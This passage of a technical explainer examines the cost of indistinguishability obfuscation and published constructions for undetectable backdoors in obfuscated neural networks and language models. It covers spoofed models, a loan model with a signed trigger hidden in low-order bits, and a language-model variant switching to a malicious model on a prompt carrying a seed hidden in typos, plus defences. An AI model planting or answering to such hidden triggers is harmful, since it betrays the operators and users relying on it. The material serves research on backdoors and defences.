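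The later version of *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* in the *Journal of the ACM* replaces SXDH with DLIN, a similar assumption about groups with a symmetric bilinear map. Under either assumption, a large quantum computer could recover the hidden exponents, so the proof only covers attacks by classical computers. *A Decade in Cryptography Research* (lakshmic5, 2026) reports from a July 2026 workshop that cryptographers now regard iO for classical computers as firmly established. The cryptographer Yuval Ishai said at the workshop that "the jury's still out" on iO that resists quantum attacks.

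### How modest polynomials multiply

The theorem establishes that the obfuscator is polynomial if the sizes of the LWE, LPN and generator problems are "large enough polynomials" in λ. It doesn't give a specific running time, which is normal in theoretical cryptography. A polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so a proof can combine any fixed number of layers without anyone calculating the total running time. Constant factors are ignored too, so a procedure that takes 10^30 × n steps counts as linear.

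*Obfuscation* (June 2026), a long explanation for programmers by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, describes the layers. The user runs one encrypted computation inside a second one, and runs both inside fully homomorphic encryption. The user must do this once for every bit of an intermediate value several megabytes long. All of this goes inside another encrypted computation, which the user repeats for every input bit.

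Even modest guesses for each layer give an enormous total. Suppose λ = 100, only three of the nested layers slow the computation down, and each multiplies the work by λ², or 10,000. Together they turn one step into 10^12 steps. A one-megabyte intermediate value has 8 million bits and the loan application has 640, so the user repeats the nested computation 8 million × 640, or about 5 billion, times. The total is about 5 × 10^21 steps for something that originally took one. A computer running a billion steps a second would take about 160,000 years.

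The exponents can also multiply instead of adding. If each layer takes time proportional to the square of its input size, four layers turn λ into λ², λ⁴, λ⁸ and finally λ¹⁶, which is 10³² at λ = 100.

Buterin estimates that running times for provably secure schemes are somewhere above λ^10, which he calls "literally galactic". At λ = 100, that is 10^20 steps. He doesn't derive the figure or tie it to a particular program, so it is best read as a rough minimum. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (July 2026), he writes that calculating the running time of one of these schemes would give an answer longer than the lifetime of the universe, which implies a good deal more than λ^10 steps. A machine doing a billion steps a second would finish 10^20 steps in about 3,200 years, and a supercomputer doing 10^18 steps a second would finish in less than two minutes. The slower machine would complete about λ^13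 steps in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang.

All these figures use a λ near 100, but the security proofs require a larger one. To show that obfuscations of two equivalent programs look alike, a typical proof changes the first program into the second, one input at a time. An attacker might gain a tiny advantage at each of the 2^n steps, where n is the input length in bits. For the total to stay below 2^−128 with 640-bit inputs, the advantage at each step has to be below 2^−768.

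The tree makes this worse, because the proof goes through all the branches at every level. In *IO Construction*, the losses multiply to about 2^(n²), so λ has to be well above n². For the loan application, n² is 409,600. With λ at only that value, λ³ is about 7 × 10^16 instead of a million, and λ^10 is about 10^56. Here λ is the setting the building blocks need so that some security remains after the proof's losses, and it no longer measures how hard the finished program is to break.

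Even this assumes that breaking the building blocks takes close to 2^λ steps. The theorems assume only sub-exponential security, meaning that an attack takes at least about 2^(λ^c) steps for some constant c above zero. If c were 1/2, λ would have to exceed n⁴, or about 1.7 × 10^11.

Nobody has found an attack that exploits these losses, so an engineer could ignore them and set λ to 100. The program might well be secure, but the proof would no longer guarantee it. Ananth and Jain note that the need for sub-exponential security seems inherent to iO, though nobody has proved that it is. The intuition is that a proof has to establish that two programs agree on every input, which in general takes exponential time.

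### Small files that run slowly

An obfuscator has three separate requirements: time to obfuscate the program, space to store the result, and evaluation time, which is how long the result takes to run on one input. A supplier obfuscates the loan model once, and the bank stores the result and runs it on every application. These requirements can be very different for the same program. The read-once program of Halevi and colleagues, for instance, took weeks to obfuscate but less than half an hour to run.

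The XiO tree can produce a program that is small but very slow to run. In the example with α = 1/2 and K = 1,000, the bank receives a program at most 2 million bits long, or 250 kilobytes. To run it, the bank has to reconstruct a program of up to 2 million bits at each of 640 levels, running the program from the level above once for each bit. That is about 1.3 billion runs. If each run takes 2 million steps, one loan decision takes about 2.6 × 10^15 steps, or a month at a billion steps a second.

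Cryptographers have greatly reduced the storage that obfuscated programs need. Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan showed how to convert any indistinguishability obfuscator, if LWE is hard, into one whose output is only twice the size of the original circuit, plus an extra term. This term is polynomial in λ, the length of the input and the depth of the circuit, but doesn't depend on the total number of gates. Obfuscation therefore roughly doubles the size of a sufficiently large program, but the program may have to be very large. If the extra term were λ^10 bits, it would take up 12.5 million terabytes at λ = 100.

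Jain, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, illustrate where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a proof has to turn a program M₁ into an equivalent program M₂ by changing a few bits at a time, without changing what the program does. If there is enough blank space after M₁, the proof can write M₂ there bit by bit, switch to running M₂, and then erase M₁. Before M₁ is erased, both programs have to fit, so the proof needs twice the space. The obfuscated program has to be that large from the start, because otherwise its size would reveal which stage of the proof it corresponds to.

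Some pairs of programs are similar enough to need less space. Jain, Jin and colleagues use this to obfuscate a large class of programs at less than twice their original size, which nobody had done before. If a developer obfuscates k programs of size ℓ together, the total size is (k + 1)ℓ plus a term in λ, because the programs can be replaced one at a time in the proof, reusing the same blank space. Ignoring the extra term, ten one-gigabyte programs would take 11 gigabytes instead of 20. For programs that always output zero, the ratio of obfuscated size to original size approaches one.

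These savings depend on a stronger kind of obfuscation, which Jain, Jin and colleagues call fully succinct iO. It splits a program into a public part and a secret part, and only the secret part affects the size of the obfuscated program. For example, a program might release a one-bit secret to anyone who solves a large public puzzle. Earlier obfuscators would have to obfuscate the puzzle along with the secret. With fully succinct iO, the obfuscated program contains only a short fingerprint, or hash, of the puzzle. The user supplies the puzzle each time, and the program first checks it against the hash. No one has yet built fully succinct iO from standard assumptions. One candidate relies on a lattice construction whose original security assumption has come under attack, although Jain, Jin and colleagues know of no attack on the construction itself.

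The hash can also make a short program slow. If the public part is one gigabyte, the program has to read and hash 8 billion bits under obfuscation on every run. If each bit takes a million steps, this alone would take three months at a billion steps a second.

"Size" in these results means the length of the stored description, which a publicly known procedure then runs. Encrypting a program barely lengthens it, so two encrypted copies take up about twice the space of the original. To run the program, however, the procedure has to expand each encrypted bit into a much larger ciphertext and then process every gate homomorphically. If that took λ³ steps per gate, a program with a billion gates would need 10^15 steps at λ = 100, even though its file had only doubled. Jain, Jin and colleagues also measure their programs as Turing machines, which can contain loops, so a program with a short description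 can take a very long time to run.

If the obfuscated program has to be a circuit, its size does limit how long it takes to run. Jain, Jin and colleagues cite a concurrent result that no obfuscator can then keep the ratio very close to one. Shi, Ma and Dai, in *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence*, aim for evaluation time that grows almost in proportion to the program's size, at least for pairs of programs with a short proof that they are equivalent. They contrast this with the "polynomial blowup" of earlier provably secure schemes. Doubling the program's size would then roughly double the evaluation time, but the evaluation time per gate could still be a high power of λ.

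## Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated neural network

Nobody can yet run iO on a useful program, but cryptographers can still prove what it would hide. In *Spoofing Generalization*, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021) applied iO to machine-learning models to ask whether a dishonest supplier could release a model that fits its training data perfectly, does no better than random guessing on everything else, and still looks sound to anyone who reads its code.

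### A model that is right only on its training data

In one of their examples, a drug company runs a large study of which patients do better on drug A and which on drug B, then publishes the data with a model that fits them. The company could design the model to give wrong advice to one group of future patients, who would then need its new drug C. Doctors could expose this by testing the model on new patients, but a second study would cost too much. Moitra and colleagues therefore assume that anyone can check whether an input is valid, but that outsiders can't efficiently produce new valid inputs.

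In "strong spoofing", the supplier's procedure outputs a model that agrees with every training example. Half the time the model is right on all valid inputs, and otherwise it is right on exactly half of them. Even with the training data and the model's full code, no efficient algorithm can tell which kind of model it has with more than two-thirds accuracy.

Moitra and colleagues proved that strong spoofing is possible given iO and a "unique" signature scheme, in which every message has exactly one valid signature. In their construction, a valid input is a random string together with the supplier's signatures on many hashes (short fingerprints) of that string. The correct answer is always 1, so the function is trivial to learn, but it is hard to tell whether an obfuscated program computes it.

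The proof starts from a program h and a signature that appears in none of the training examples. Let h′ be the same program, except that it returns nothing on inputs containing that signature. If a detector could tell obfuscated copies of h and h′ apart, an attacker could use it to forge the signature. The attacker would write a third program that returns nothing on those inputs only if the signature's first bit is 0. The attacker doesn't need to know the signature to write this program, because the program can read it from the input. The third program behaves exactly like h if the bit is 1 and exactly like h′ if it is 0. Under iO, its obfuscated copy is indistinguishable from an obfuscated copy of the program it matches, so the detector reveals the bit. Repeating this for every bit yields the whole signature, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme.

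The proof repeats this step, removing one signature at a time from both the good program and the bad one, until each program returns answers only on the training examples. The two agree there, so iO makes them indistinguishable. With 1,000 training examples and 128 hash functions, each hash has 4,096 possible values, so the proof needs at most about 524,000 removals for each program.

Moitra and colleagues also proved a weaker result that needs no obfuscation or unproven assumptions. For any fixed exponent c, a supplier with enough computing time can fool every detector limited to about n^c steps.

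Spoofing wouldn't work on the bank in the loan example, because the bank receives new applications all the time and would soon notice a model that was wrong on half of them. The consultancy needs a model that stays accurate on ordinary applications and gives wrong answers only on inputs that nobody else can find.

### From network to circuit and back

Kalavasis and colleagues construct such a model with iO, a PRG and digital signatures. iO works on Boolean circuits, but the bank expects a neural network, so the consultancy has to convert in both directions:

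1. Train a network f in the usual way.
2. Convert f into a Boolean circuit C.
3. Add a trigger check to C.
4. Obfuscate the result with iO.
5. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a network.

An honest supplier follows the same steps but skips the third. Kalavasis and colleagues call this the honest obfuscated pipeline.

In step 2, the inputs to the network are numbers between 0 and 1. The conversion keeps the first k binary digits of each number and compiles the network's arithmetic into gates. How much error this causes depends on how sharply the network responds to its inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that f is L-Lipschitz, which means that if no input moves by more than δ, the output moves by at most L × δ. Write T_k(x) for the input cut to k bits per number, and T⁻¹ for the step that turns the circuit's output bits back into a number. Then, for every x,

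|f(x) − T⁻¹(C(T_k(x)))| ≤ L/2^k.

In words, the circuit's output is within L/2^k of the network's, because cutting off the later digits moves each input by at most 1/2^k. The circuit is also almost as smooth as the network. On two inputs x and x′, its outputs differ by at most

L/2^(k−1) + L‖x − x′‖∞,

where ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single number. Suppose the loan application has twenty fields of 32 bits and L is 10. The error is then at most about two billionths, so the decision could change only for an applicant whose score was that close to the threshold for approval.

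Step 5 rebuilds the circuit from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The gates are easy to build. On bits, OR is max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), AND is min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a), and NOT is 1 − a.

Extracting the bits from the input is harder. The first binary digit of a number jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, but the output of a ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump. The construction uses a very steep ramp instead. For a 32-bit field, it computes 2^40 × (x − 1/2) and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. An input of 0.6 gives 1 and 0.4 gives 0, but 1/2 + 2^−41 gives 1/2, which isn't a valid bit.

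Kalavasis and colleagues deal with this by adapting a method from earlier work on the complexity of gradient descent. For an input with n fields, the network makes 2n + 1 copies of the input, shifts each one slightly further than the last, runs the circuit on all of them and outputs the median. At least n + 2 of the copies are far enough from every jump to give correct bits. For the loan application, that is at least 22 of the 41 copies. The finished network therefore contains 41 copies of the obfuscated circuit.

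If the circuit's output changes by at most ε whenever no input moves by more than 1/2^k, the finished network g satisfies

|T⁻¹(C(T_k(x))) − g(x)| ≤ 2ε.

By the smoothness bound above, the honest circuit has ε = 3L/2^k. Obfuscation doesn't change what the circuit computes, so the full conversion from f to g changes the output by at most 7L/2^k. With L = 10 and k = 32, that is about 16 billionths.

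### The trigger check

In step 3, the consultancy divides the bits of an application into three parts. The first part, m, contains the leading bits of every field, which an applicant can't change without someone noticing. The low-order bits form the other two parts, u, which has λ₁ bits and holds a PRG seed, and v, which has λ₂ bits and holds a signature.

If both are 128 bits long, the trigger takes up 256 bits. Spread over twenty 32-bit fields, it uses 13 low-order bits per field and leaves 19 leading bits. Setting the trigger then changes a field by less than 2^−19 of its range, or a salary by less than 2 on a scale up to 1,000,000. But the bank's system would have to store salaries in steps of about 0.0002. The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues uses at least 256 bits per field beyond the leading ones. The application would grow from 640 bits to at least 5,500, and longer inputs make iO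 require much more computation.

The consultancy draws a random seed s\*, computes the 256-bit string r = PRG(s\*), and generates a secret signing key and a public key pk. It then builds the circuit

Cᵣ(m, u, v) = Ĉ(m) · t + C(m, u, v) · (1 − t),

where t = 1 if PRG(u) = r and Verify(pk, m, v) = 1, and t = 0 otherwise. Verify is the signature scheme's public checking procedure. Ĉ is a circuit for whatever the model should do once someone triggers the backdoor. In the loan model, Ĉ always outputs approval, and in the version for language models it is a second, malicious model.

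When a customer pays for an approval, the consultancy signs the leading bits m of that customer's application. It then tells the customer to set u to s\* and v to the signature. Both tests pass, t becomes 1, and the model approves the loan. On every application without a valid trigger, Cᵣ gives the same output as C.

The formula stores r and the public key, but not s\* or the signing key. If the circuit weren't obfuscated, someone reading it could see the check but still couldn't feasibly find a seed that passes it.

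The argument by Kalavasis and colleagues that the trigger still works after step 5 has a gap. They apply the bound of 2ε to triggered inputs, but the bound is only useful if the circuit is smooth. The backdoored circuit isn't smooth, since changing one bit of a trigger can turn an approval back into a refusal. The network still gives the right answer on triggered inputs because a triggered application consists of exact 32-bit fractions, and the largest shift is only half the distance from one such fraction to the next. Forty of the 41 shifted copies therefore produce the same bits as the application itself, and the median is an approval.

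### Why the backdoor is undetectable

iO only hides the difference between circuits that agree on every input, and Cᵣ and C disagree on triggered ones. The proof gets around this by changing r into a string for which no triggered inputs exist.

1. Start with an obfuscated copy of Cᵣ, where r = PRG(s\*). This is the real backdoored model.
2. Replace r with a truly random string of the same length, twice as long as the seed. No efficient algorithm can notice the change. If some detector could, anyone could use it to break the PRG: given a string, they would build Cᵣ around it, obfuscate the circuit and run the detector on the result.
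3. A random string of this length almost certainly has no seed. PRG(u) = r is then false for every u, so the check never passes, even with a valid signature. Cᵣ now gives the same output as C on every possible input.
4. Since the two circuits compute the same function, iO guarantees that no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart, provided they are also the same size.

So an obfuscated backdoored circuit looks like an obfuscated circuit with a random r, which in turn looks like the obfuscated honest circuit. For any efficient detector A, the total difference is small:

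|Pr[A(iO(λ, C)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(λ, Cᵣ)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ) + negl(λ₁), with r = PRG(s\*).

Turning the circuits back into networks doesn't help the detector. The conversion is public and efficient, so anyone who could tell the two networks apart could also tell the circuits apart by converting them first.

A toy version with 2-bit seeds shows how the third step works. Suppose the generator maps the four seeds like this:

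| Seed | Output |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0110 |
| 01 | 1011 |
| 10 | 0001 |
| 11 | 1100 |

If the consultancy picks the seed 01, the circuit stores 1011, and an input with u = 01 passes the first test. At most four of the 16 four-bit strings have a seed, so a string chosen at random has at least a 75 per cent chance of having none. The string 0111 has no seed, so a circuit that stores it can never trigger.

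The toy version isn't secure, because a detector given r could try all four seeds, and because a random string has a seed a quarter of the time. With 128-bit seeds, the chance that a random string has a seed is at most 2^−128, and there are far too many seeds to try them all.

iO hides whether the network contains a check at all, and the PRG hides whether any input can pass it.

### Why a hard puzzle isn't enough

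The check is essentially a puzzle that only the consultancy can solve, but being hard may not be enough for a puzzle to work. Kalavasis and colleagues consider SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. For example, a = 1 and b = 0 makes (a OR b) AND (NOT b) true. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that works on every formula. The consultancy might build its check around a formula with a solution, while honest models contained a formula without one, and hope that nobody could tell the two apart.

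This fails because SAT being hard means only that no single efficient algorithm solves all formulas. Undetectability has to hold against every efficient algorithm, including one that has the solution to this particular formula written into it. Such an algorithm exists for any formula with a solution, and it only needs to plug in the solution and check it.

The consultancy therefore has to draw its puzzle at random from a source of puzzles that are hard on average, so that no algorithm fixed in advance can already contain the answer. Cryptographers don't know whether SAT is hard on average. The security of a PRG applies to random seeds, so it provides the average-case hardness the proof needs. The consultancy also knows the solution, because it picks the seed first and computes the string from it.

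### What the signatures add

The undetectability proof would work without signatures, but they make the backdoor non-replicable. If s\* alone were enough to trigger the backdoor, a customer could pass s\* on as easily as a password. A signed trigger works only on applications with the same leading bits as the one it was signed for. If an application has twenty 19-bit fields, all twenty values must be almost the same as in that application.

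Signatures can't replace the PRG, at least in this proof. Every application has a valid signature, even though only the consultancy can compute it. A circuit that tested only signatures would therefore always differ from the honest one on some inputs, and iO would not guarantee that the obfuscated versions of the two circuits are indistinguishable.

The backdoor doesn't need obfuscation to be non-replicable, although Kalavasis and colleagues write that it does, because otherwise anyone inspecting the network could see the secret signing key. In their formula, the circuit needs only the public key to check a signature, so the signing key can stay with the consultancy. Customers couldn't forge a trigger for a different application even if they had the circuit in plain form.

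### Making both circuits the same size

iO hides how a circuit works but not how big it is. Cᵣ contains everything in C plus a PRG, a signature check and Ĉ, so it has more gates. If the consultancy obfuscated both circuits as they stood, the backdoored model would probably come out larger, and a bank that knew the right size could simply look at the length of the file.

The honest supplier therefore has to add idle gates to C until it is as large as Cᵣ. Kalavasis and colleagues include the equal-size condition in their definition of iO, but they don't mention the padding in their construction or proof. Moitra and colleagues include the padding explicitly. Their definition of iO also requires equal running times, so they pad every program to a fixed length and make it wait until a fixed step to output its answer.

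Padding is a technical fix, but it oddly requires the honest supplier to leave room for a backdoor it doesn't intend to add. Suppliers could meet this requirement by all routinely rounding up the size of their circuits, for example to the next power of two. If the honest loan circuit had 1 billion gates and the trigger check took another 10 million, both versions would then have 2^30 gates, or about 1.07 billion.

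### Undetectable compared with what?

The theorem compares the backdoored model with an honest model that has also been obfuscated, not with a network straight out of training. An ordinary trained network would look very different, because it has no ramps of slope 2^40 and doesn't contain 41 copies of the same unreadable circuit. The bank could see at once that the supplier had obfuscated the model, but it couldn't tell whether the supplier had added a backdoor first.

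Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) first presented their result as a backdoor for deep neural networks in general, in a June 2024 paper titled *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models*. Its formal definition already compared two outputs of one algorithm, Plant, which obfuscated the network whether or not it added a backdoor. By September, they had made this clearer by referring to "obfuscated" networks in the title and explicitly assuming an honest pipeline that obfuscates the network. The later version also states that a white-box undetectable backdoor for arbitrary training procedures is unlikely to exist.

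How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on whether honest suppliers would obfuscate their models. If only dishonest suppliers did, the bank could identify them by the obfuscation alone, but it couldn't if all honest suppliers did too.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest firms have good reasons to obfuscate their neural networks. A competitor with a model's weights could work out how the firm built it, or reuse parts of it as a starting point for other tasks. Weights can also reveal training data, which might include people's financial records if the firm supplies a bank. For these reasons, many developers of large language models keep the weights secret and answer queries on their own computers. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that with obfuscation, these developers could hand over the model and let customers pay for the computing. They compare this to Microsoft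 distributing Office as machine code without the source code.

Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge some limits to the argument. Obfuscation doesn't stop attacks that only need a model's answers, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Firms would need other protections against such attacks.

Kalavasis and colleagues write that a successfully obfuscated model would reveal nothing beyond its answers to queries, which is a stronger guarantee than iO provides. This guarantee, called virtual black-box obfuscation, is impossible for programs in general, and nobody has proved that iO hides a network's trade secrets or training data.

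A more basic objection is that no firm can follow the honest pipeline, because iO requires too much computation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe iO constructions as "concretely inefficient" and far from practical. They also object that the theorem's models are contrived, because even the honest ones have to contain obfuscated circuits. Nor would obfuscation save computing costs, since a customer would have to do vastly more work to run the obfuscated model than the supplier does to run the original.

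Companies use more practical ways to make software hard to read, such as compiling it to machine code, but none provides the guarantee that step 4 of the proof relies on. Someone might well hide a backdoor in a model with such tools, and Kalavasis and colleagues suggest this as a direction for future work. They also leave open whether a cryptographic tool weaker than iO would be enough.

### Destroying the trigger

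The bank could protect itself without detecting the backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that adding noise to each application would scramble the low-order bits. For example, the bank could replace the last 13 bits of every field with random bits before running the model. A 256-bit trigger would survive with probability about 2^−256. If L is 10, an ordinary applicant's score would change by at most about 0.00002.

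The bank could even use this to catch customers who had paid for an approval. It would run the model on the application as submitted, then again with new low-order bits. If the model approved the first and clearly refused the second, the original bits probably held a trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls this dynamic detection, because it examines a particular input as it arrives, whereas static detection examines only the model. Goldwasser and colleagues had already proposed a defence of this kind, which averages the model's output over random changes to the input and works if the model is smooth enough.

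This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about a detector that has the model but no triggered application. Kalavasis and colleagues reply that an attacker could modify the backdoor to get past any particular defence, as has often happened with backdoors in cryptography. They don't give a modified attack, because they see their contribution as proving that such vulnerabilities exist.

In the loan model, if the bank scrambles the last 13 bits of each field, the consultancy could put the trigger in the 13 bits before those. Setting the trigger could then change a salary by up to about 15,600 instead of less than 2, and a clerk might notice. The bank could scramble the earlier 13 bits as well, but with L = 10 an honest applicant's score could then move by as much as 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to change some decisions.

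The consultancy might do better to avoid numerical fields. The construction only requires that the customer can choose the trigger bits, so the bits could go in an email address, where 50 random letters and digits hold more than 256 bits. The bank can't add noise to an email address without making it a different address, but it can leave email addresses out of the model's input.

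## Backdoored language models and an estimate of their size

A trigger can be hidden in the last digits of a number such as a salary. Sentences have no equivalent, so Kalavasis and colleagues had to find another place for the trigger to extend their construction to language models. In one of their examples, a student uses a backdoored model to alter academic records. The student might do this by hiding a code in an ordinary-looking message to a university's AI assistant.

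### Two models and a misspelled prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes a window of tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To generate longer text, it picks a token, adds it to the window and runs again.

The dishonest supplier starts with two language models, an honest one and a malicious version of it. The supplier converts them into circuits C and Ĉ and joins these into a single circuit. For a prompt t,

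Cᵣ(t) = Ĉ(t) if PRG(σ⁻¹(t)) = r, and C(t) otherwise.

Here the procedure σ⁻¹ reads a hidden string of bits out of the prompt, and r is again the PRG's output on a secret seed s\*. The supplier obfuscates Cᵣ and turns the result back into a network. This conversion is easier than for the loan model because tokens are already discrete, so the network doesn't need steep ramps or 41 shifted copies of the circuit.

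To hide the seed, the student uses a steganographic function, σ. Steganography means concealing one message inside another. The function σ takes a prompt x and a string of bits m, and returns an altered prompt from which σ⁻¹ can recover the bits:

σ⁻¹(σ(x, m)) = m for every x and m.

The student sends σ(t, s\*) instead of t, and the malicious model answers.

Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable σ exists and don't build one. They illustrate the idea with a dictionary of common typos, in which the correct spelling of a word stands for 0 and the misspelling for 1, so "receive" would be a 0 and "recieve" a 1. A random 128-bit seed has about 64 ones, so the student would need a message with at least 128 words from the dictionary and would have to misspell about 64 of them. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, that means misspelling about one word in twelve. The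 definition requires σ to work on every prompt, but a short message couldn't hold the seed.

The definition is very weak in another way, because it requires that σ⁻¹ can recover the code but doesn't require the altered prompt to keep its meaning or look normal. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token can carry 17 bits, so σ could overwrite the last eight tokens of the prompt with the seed. The theorem would still hold, but every triggered message would end in gibberish. White-box undetectability is about what someone can learn from the model, while whether a person reading the incoming prompts would notice the trigger depends entirely on σ.

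The university could also erase the code by passing each prompt through a second language model that fixes typos, as Kalavasis and colleagues suggest. The supplier might then hide the bits in choices between synonyms, and the university might respond by paraphrasing every prompt.

The language-model version leaves out the signatures, so its backdoor is replicable. Anyone who learns s\* can hide it in any prompt, and anyone who knows the typo dictionary can read s\* from a single triggered message. In the loan model, the signature covers the leading digits, which stay the same when the customer changes the trailing ones. Kalavasis and colleagues note that text has no obvious equivalent of leading digits. They leave open even how to define non-replicability for language models.

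With the typo scheme, the supplier could partly solve this by signing the correctly spelled version of the prompt and hiding both the seed and the signature in the typos. If a student copied the typos into a different request, the signature check would fail. But the message would need 256 dictionary words instead of 128, and someone would still have to decide how much rewording makes a prompt a new one.

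### An honest model with room for a second one

iO protects only circuits of equal size, and here the backdoored circuit contains a whole extra language model. The proof for language models in Kalavasis and colleagues relies on their general proof for circuits, so it lacks a padding step too, and here the difference in size is far larger than in the loan model.

Padding fixes the proof, but an honest supplier of a model with 7 billion parameters would have to add enough idle gates for another 7 billion. Rounding circuits up to the next power of two, which could cover the difference in size in the loan model, doesn't work here because doubling a circuit always makes it round up to the following power of two.

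A better circuit would avoid almost all of this padding. If the two models differ only in their weights, the supplier could include one copy of the network and use the trigger check to select the weights. Let t be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The supplier fixes every weight bit that is the same in both models, connects each bit that is 1 only in the malicious model to t, and connects each bit that is 1 only in the honest model to NOT t. The circuit then runs the honest model on ordinary prompts and the malicious one on triggered prompts.

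Apart from the trigger check, this takes only one additional gate, as long as the honest circuit also uses multipliers that accept any weight, which are larger than multipliers simplified for one fixed set of weights. The proof still holds, because t is always 0 once r is a random string with no seed. Kalavasis and colleagues don't propose this design, but it shows that the second model is specific to their circuit. An honest supplier would have to leave room for anything from a trigger check to a complete second model, depending on the design.

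### An estimate for a small model

The theorem gives the supplier's running time only as a polynomial in the sizes of the two circuits, the vocabulary and the security parameters. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which takes a different approach to hiding backdoors, describes iO as still impractical. The following estimate is only a rough illustration of how impractical it is, and several of its inputs are guesses.

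This estimate is for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens. A transformer, the usual type of language model, does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so this model needs about 7 × 10⁹ multiply-adds per token. This way of counting is standard and is used, for example, in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

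Each multiply-add multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a 32-bit running total. This takes about 480 gates if exclusive-or gates are available, and about 800 with only AND, OR and NOT. At 500 gates each, the multiply-adds for one token take 3.5 × 10¹² gates, and those for the whole prompt take 3.5 × 10¹⁵.

This leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, called attention, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. A formula in *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting heart recordings with language models, gives the total number of operations for reading a prompt as

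2pT + 4LdT² + 2dV,

where p is the number of parameters, T the number of tokens, L the number of layers, d their width and V the size of the vocabulary. With 32 layers of width 4,096, which is typical for a model of this size, the attention term adds less than 4 per cent at 1,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens it would be almost four times as large as the first term.

The last input is the cost of obfuscation. Suppose that evaluating one obfuscated gate takes λ¹⁰ operations, or 10²⁰ at λ = 100. The figure comes from Buterin's *Obfuscation*, where it is a rough minimum for the running time of a whole scheme. Applying it to each gate is an assumption. The obfuscated model then needs

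3.5 × 10¹⁵ × 10²⁰ = 3.5 × 10³⁵ operations

to produce one token. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 11 billion years, not much less than the age of the universe. A 200-token answer would take more than 2 trillion years.

The total is proportional to the number of parameters, the gates per multiply-add and the length of the prompt. The exponent of λ matters far more than any of these, and it is also the least certain. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others:

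| Change | Time per output token |
|---|---|
| No change | 11 billion years |
| 70 billion parameters | 110 billion years |
| 16-bit arithmetic, at about 1,600 gates per multiply-add | 35 billion years |
| 100-token prompt | 1.1 billion years |
| λ = 120 | 69 billion years |
| 10²¹ operations a second | 11 million years |
| λ⁶ operations per gate | 110 years |
| λ⁴ operations per gate | 4 days |

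To produce one token a second on the same supercomputer, an obfuscator could spend fewer than 300 operations on each gate.

The estimate also shows that λ = 100 is too low for a program this large. Breaking a scheme at that setting takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 1.3 × 10³⁰. If each step is one operation, generating a single token takes more than 250,000 times as much computation as breaking the obfuscation. At λ = 160, an attack would take as much computation as generating tens of billions of tokens, but each token would then take more than a trillion years to generate.

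### Reading the prompt again for every token

Ordinary software avoids some of this work by storing intermediate results for each token when it first reads the prompt, then reusing them. Generating a new token therefore takes about one-thousandth as much work as reading a 1,000-token prompt. The circuit in the construction has no memory, so it has to process the whole window for every new token.

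In principle, the supplier could make the circuit output its intermediate results in encrypted form and accept them back as input on the next run. This would cut the number of gates by a factor of about 1,000. But a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 typically stores two numbers per token for each layer and unit of width, so the results for 1,000 tokens come to about 2 billion bits. These would all become input bits, and obfuscation requires far more resources when inputs are longer.

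At 17 bits per token, a 1,000-token prompt takes up 17,000 bits, compared with 640 for the loan application. Kalavasis and colleagues instead represent each token as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. With 131,072 possible tokens, the same prompt would take up about 131 million bits. A sensible supplier would use the short form as input and expand it inside the circuit.

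Even 17,000 bits is far beyond what anyone has tried. PSE, a research group that works on privacy for Ethereum, set a 2026 target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits, and 64 bits is less than four tokens.

The tree method described earlier re-encrypts the entire program once for each input bit. At 8 bits per weight, the model is 56 billion bits long, so the user would have to re-encrypt about 10¹⁵ bits before evaluating the first gate. The security proof also loses more security as inputs get longer. With a loss of about 2^(n²) for an n-bit input, λ would have to exceed 289 million, and λ¹⁰ would be about 4 × 10⁸⁴ instead of 10²⁰. The estimate of 11 billion years ignores this loss, so it describes a model without a full security proof.

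### Why a short file doesn't help

Jain and colleagues note that for programs written as Turing machines, existing methods give an obfuscated program whose size doesn't depend on how long the program runs. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to machines that accept inputs of any length, under weaker assumptions. Its guarantee covers pairs of machines that a certain formal system can prove equivalent. It might not cover the backdoor, because the proof would have to show that a particular random string r has no seed, and there may be no short proof of that.

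Suppose a method like this worked and gave the supplier a file about twice as long as the original model, or about 14 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, plus an overhead that depends on λ. The file is short because a separate program runs it, reusing the same instructions many times. But the theorem guarantees a neural network, so the last step of the pipeline has to produce one. A feed-forward network has no loops, and each unit computes only once per run, so the supplier has to unroll each loop and provide separate units for every repetition.

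The network therefore has to be about as large as the number of operations needed to run it, which is an estimated 3.5 × 10³⁵. If each operation took one unit and each unit fit in a single silicon atom, the network would weigh about 16 million tonnes.

The supplier could skip the last step and give the customer the short file together with the program that runs it. This would solve the storage problem, but generating each token would still take 11 billion years.

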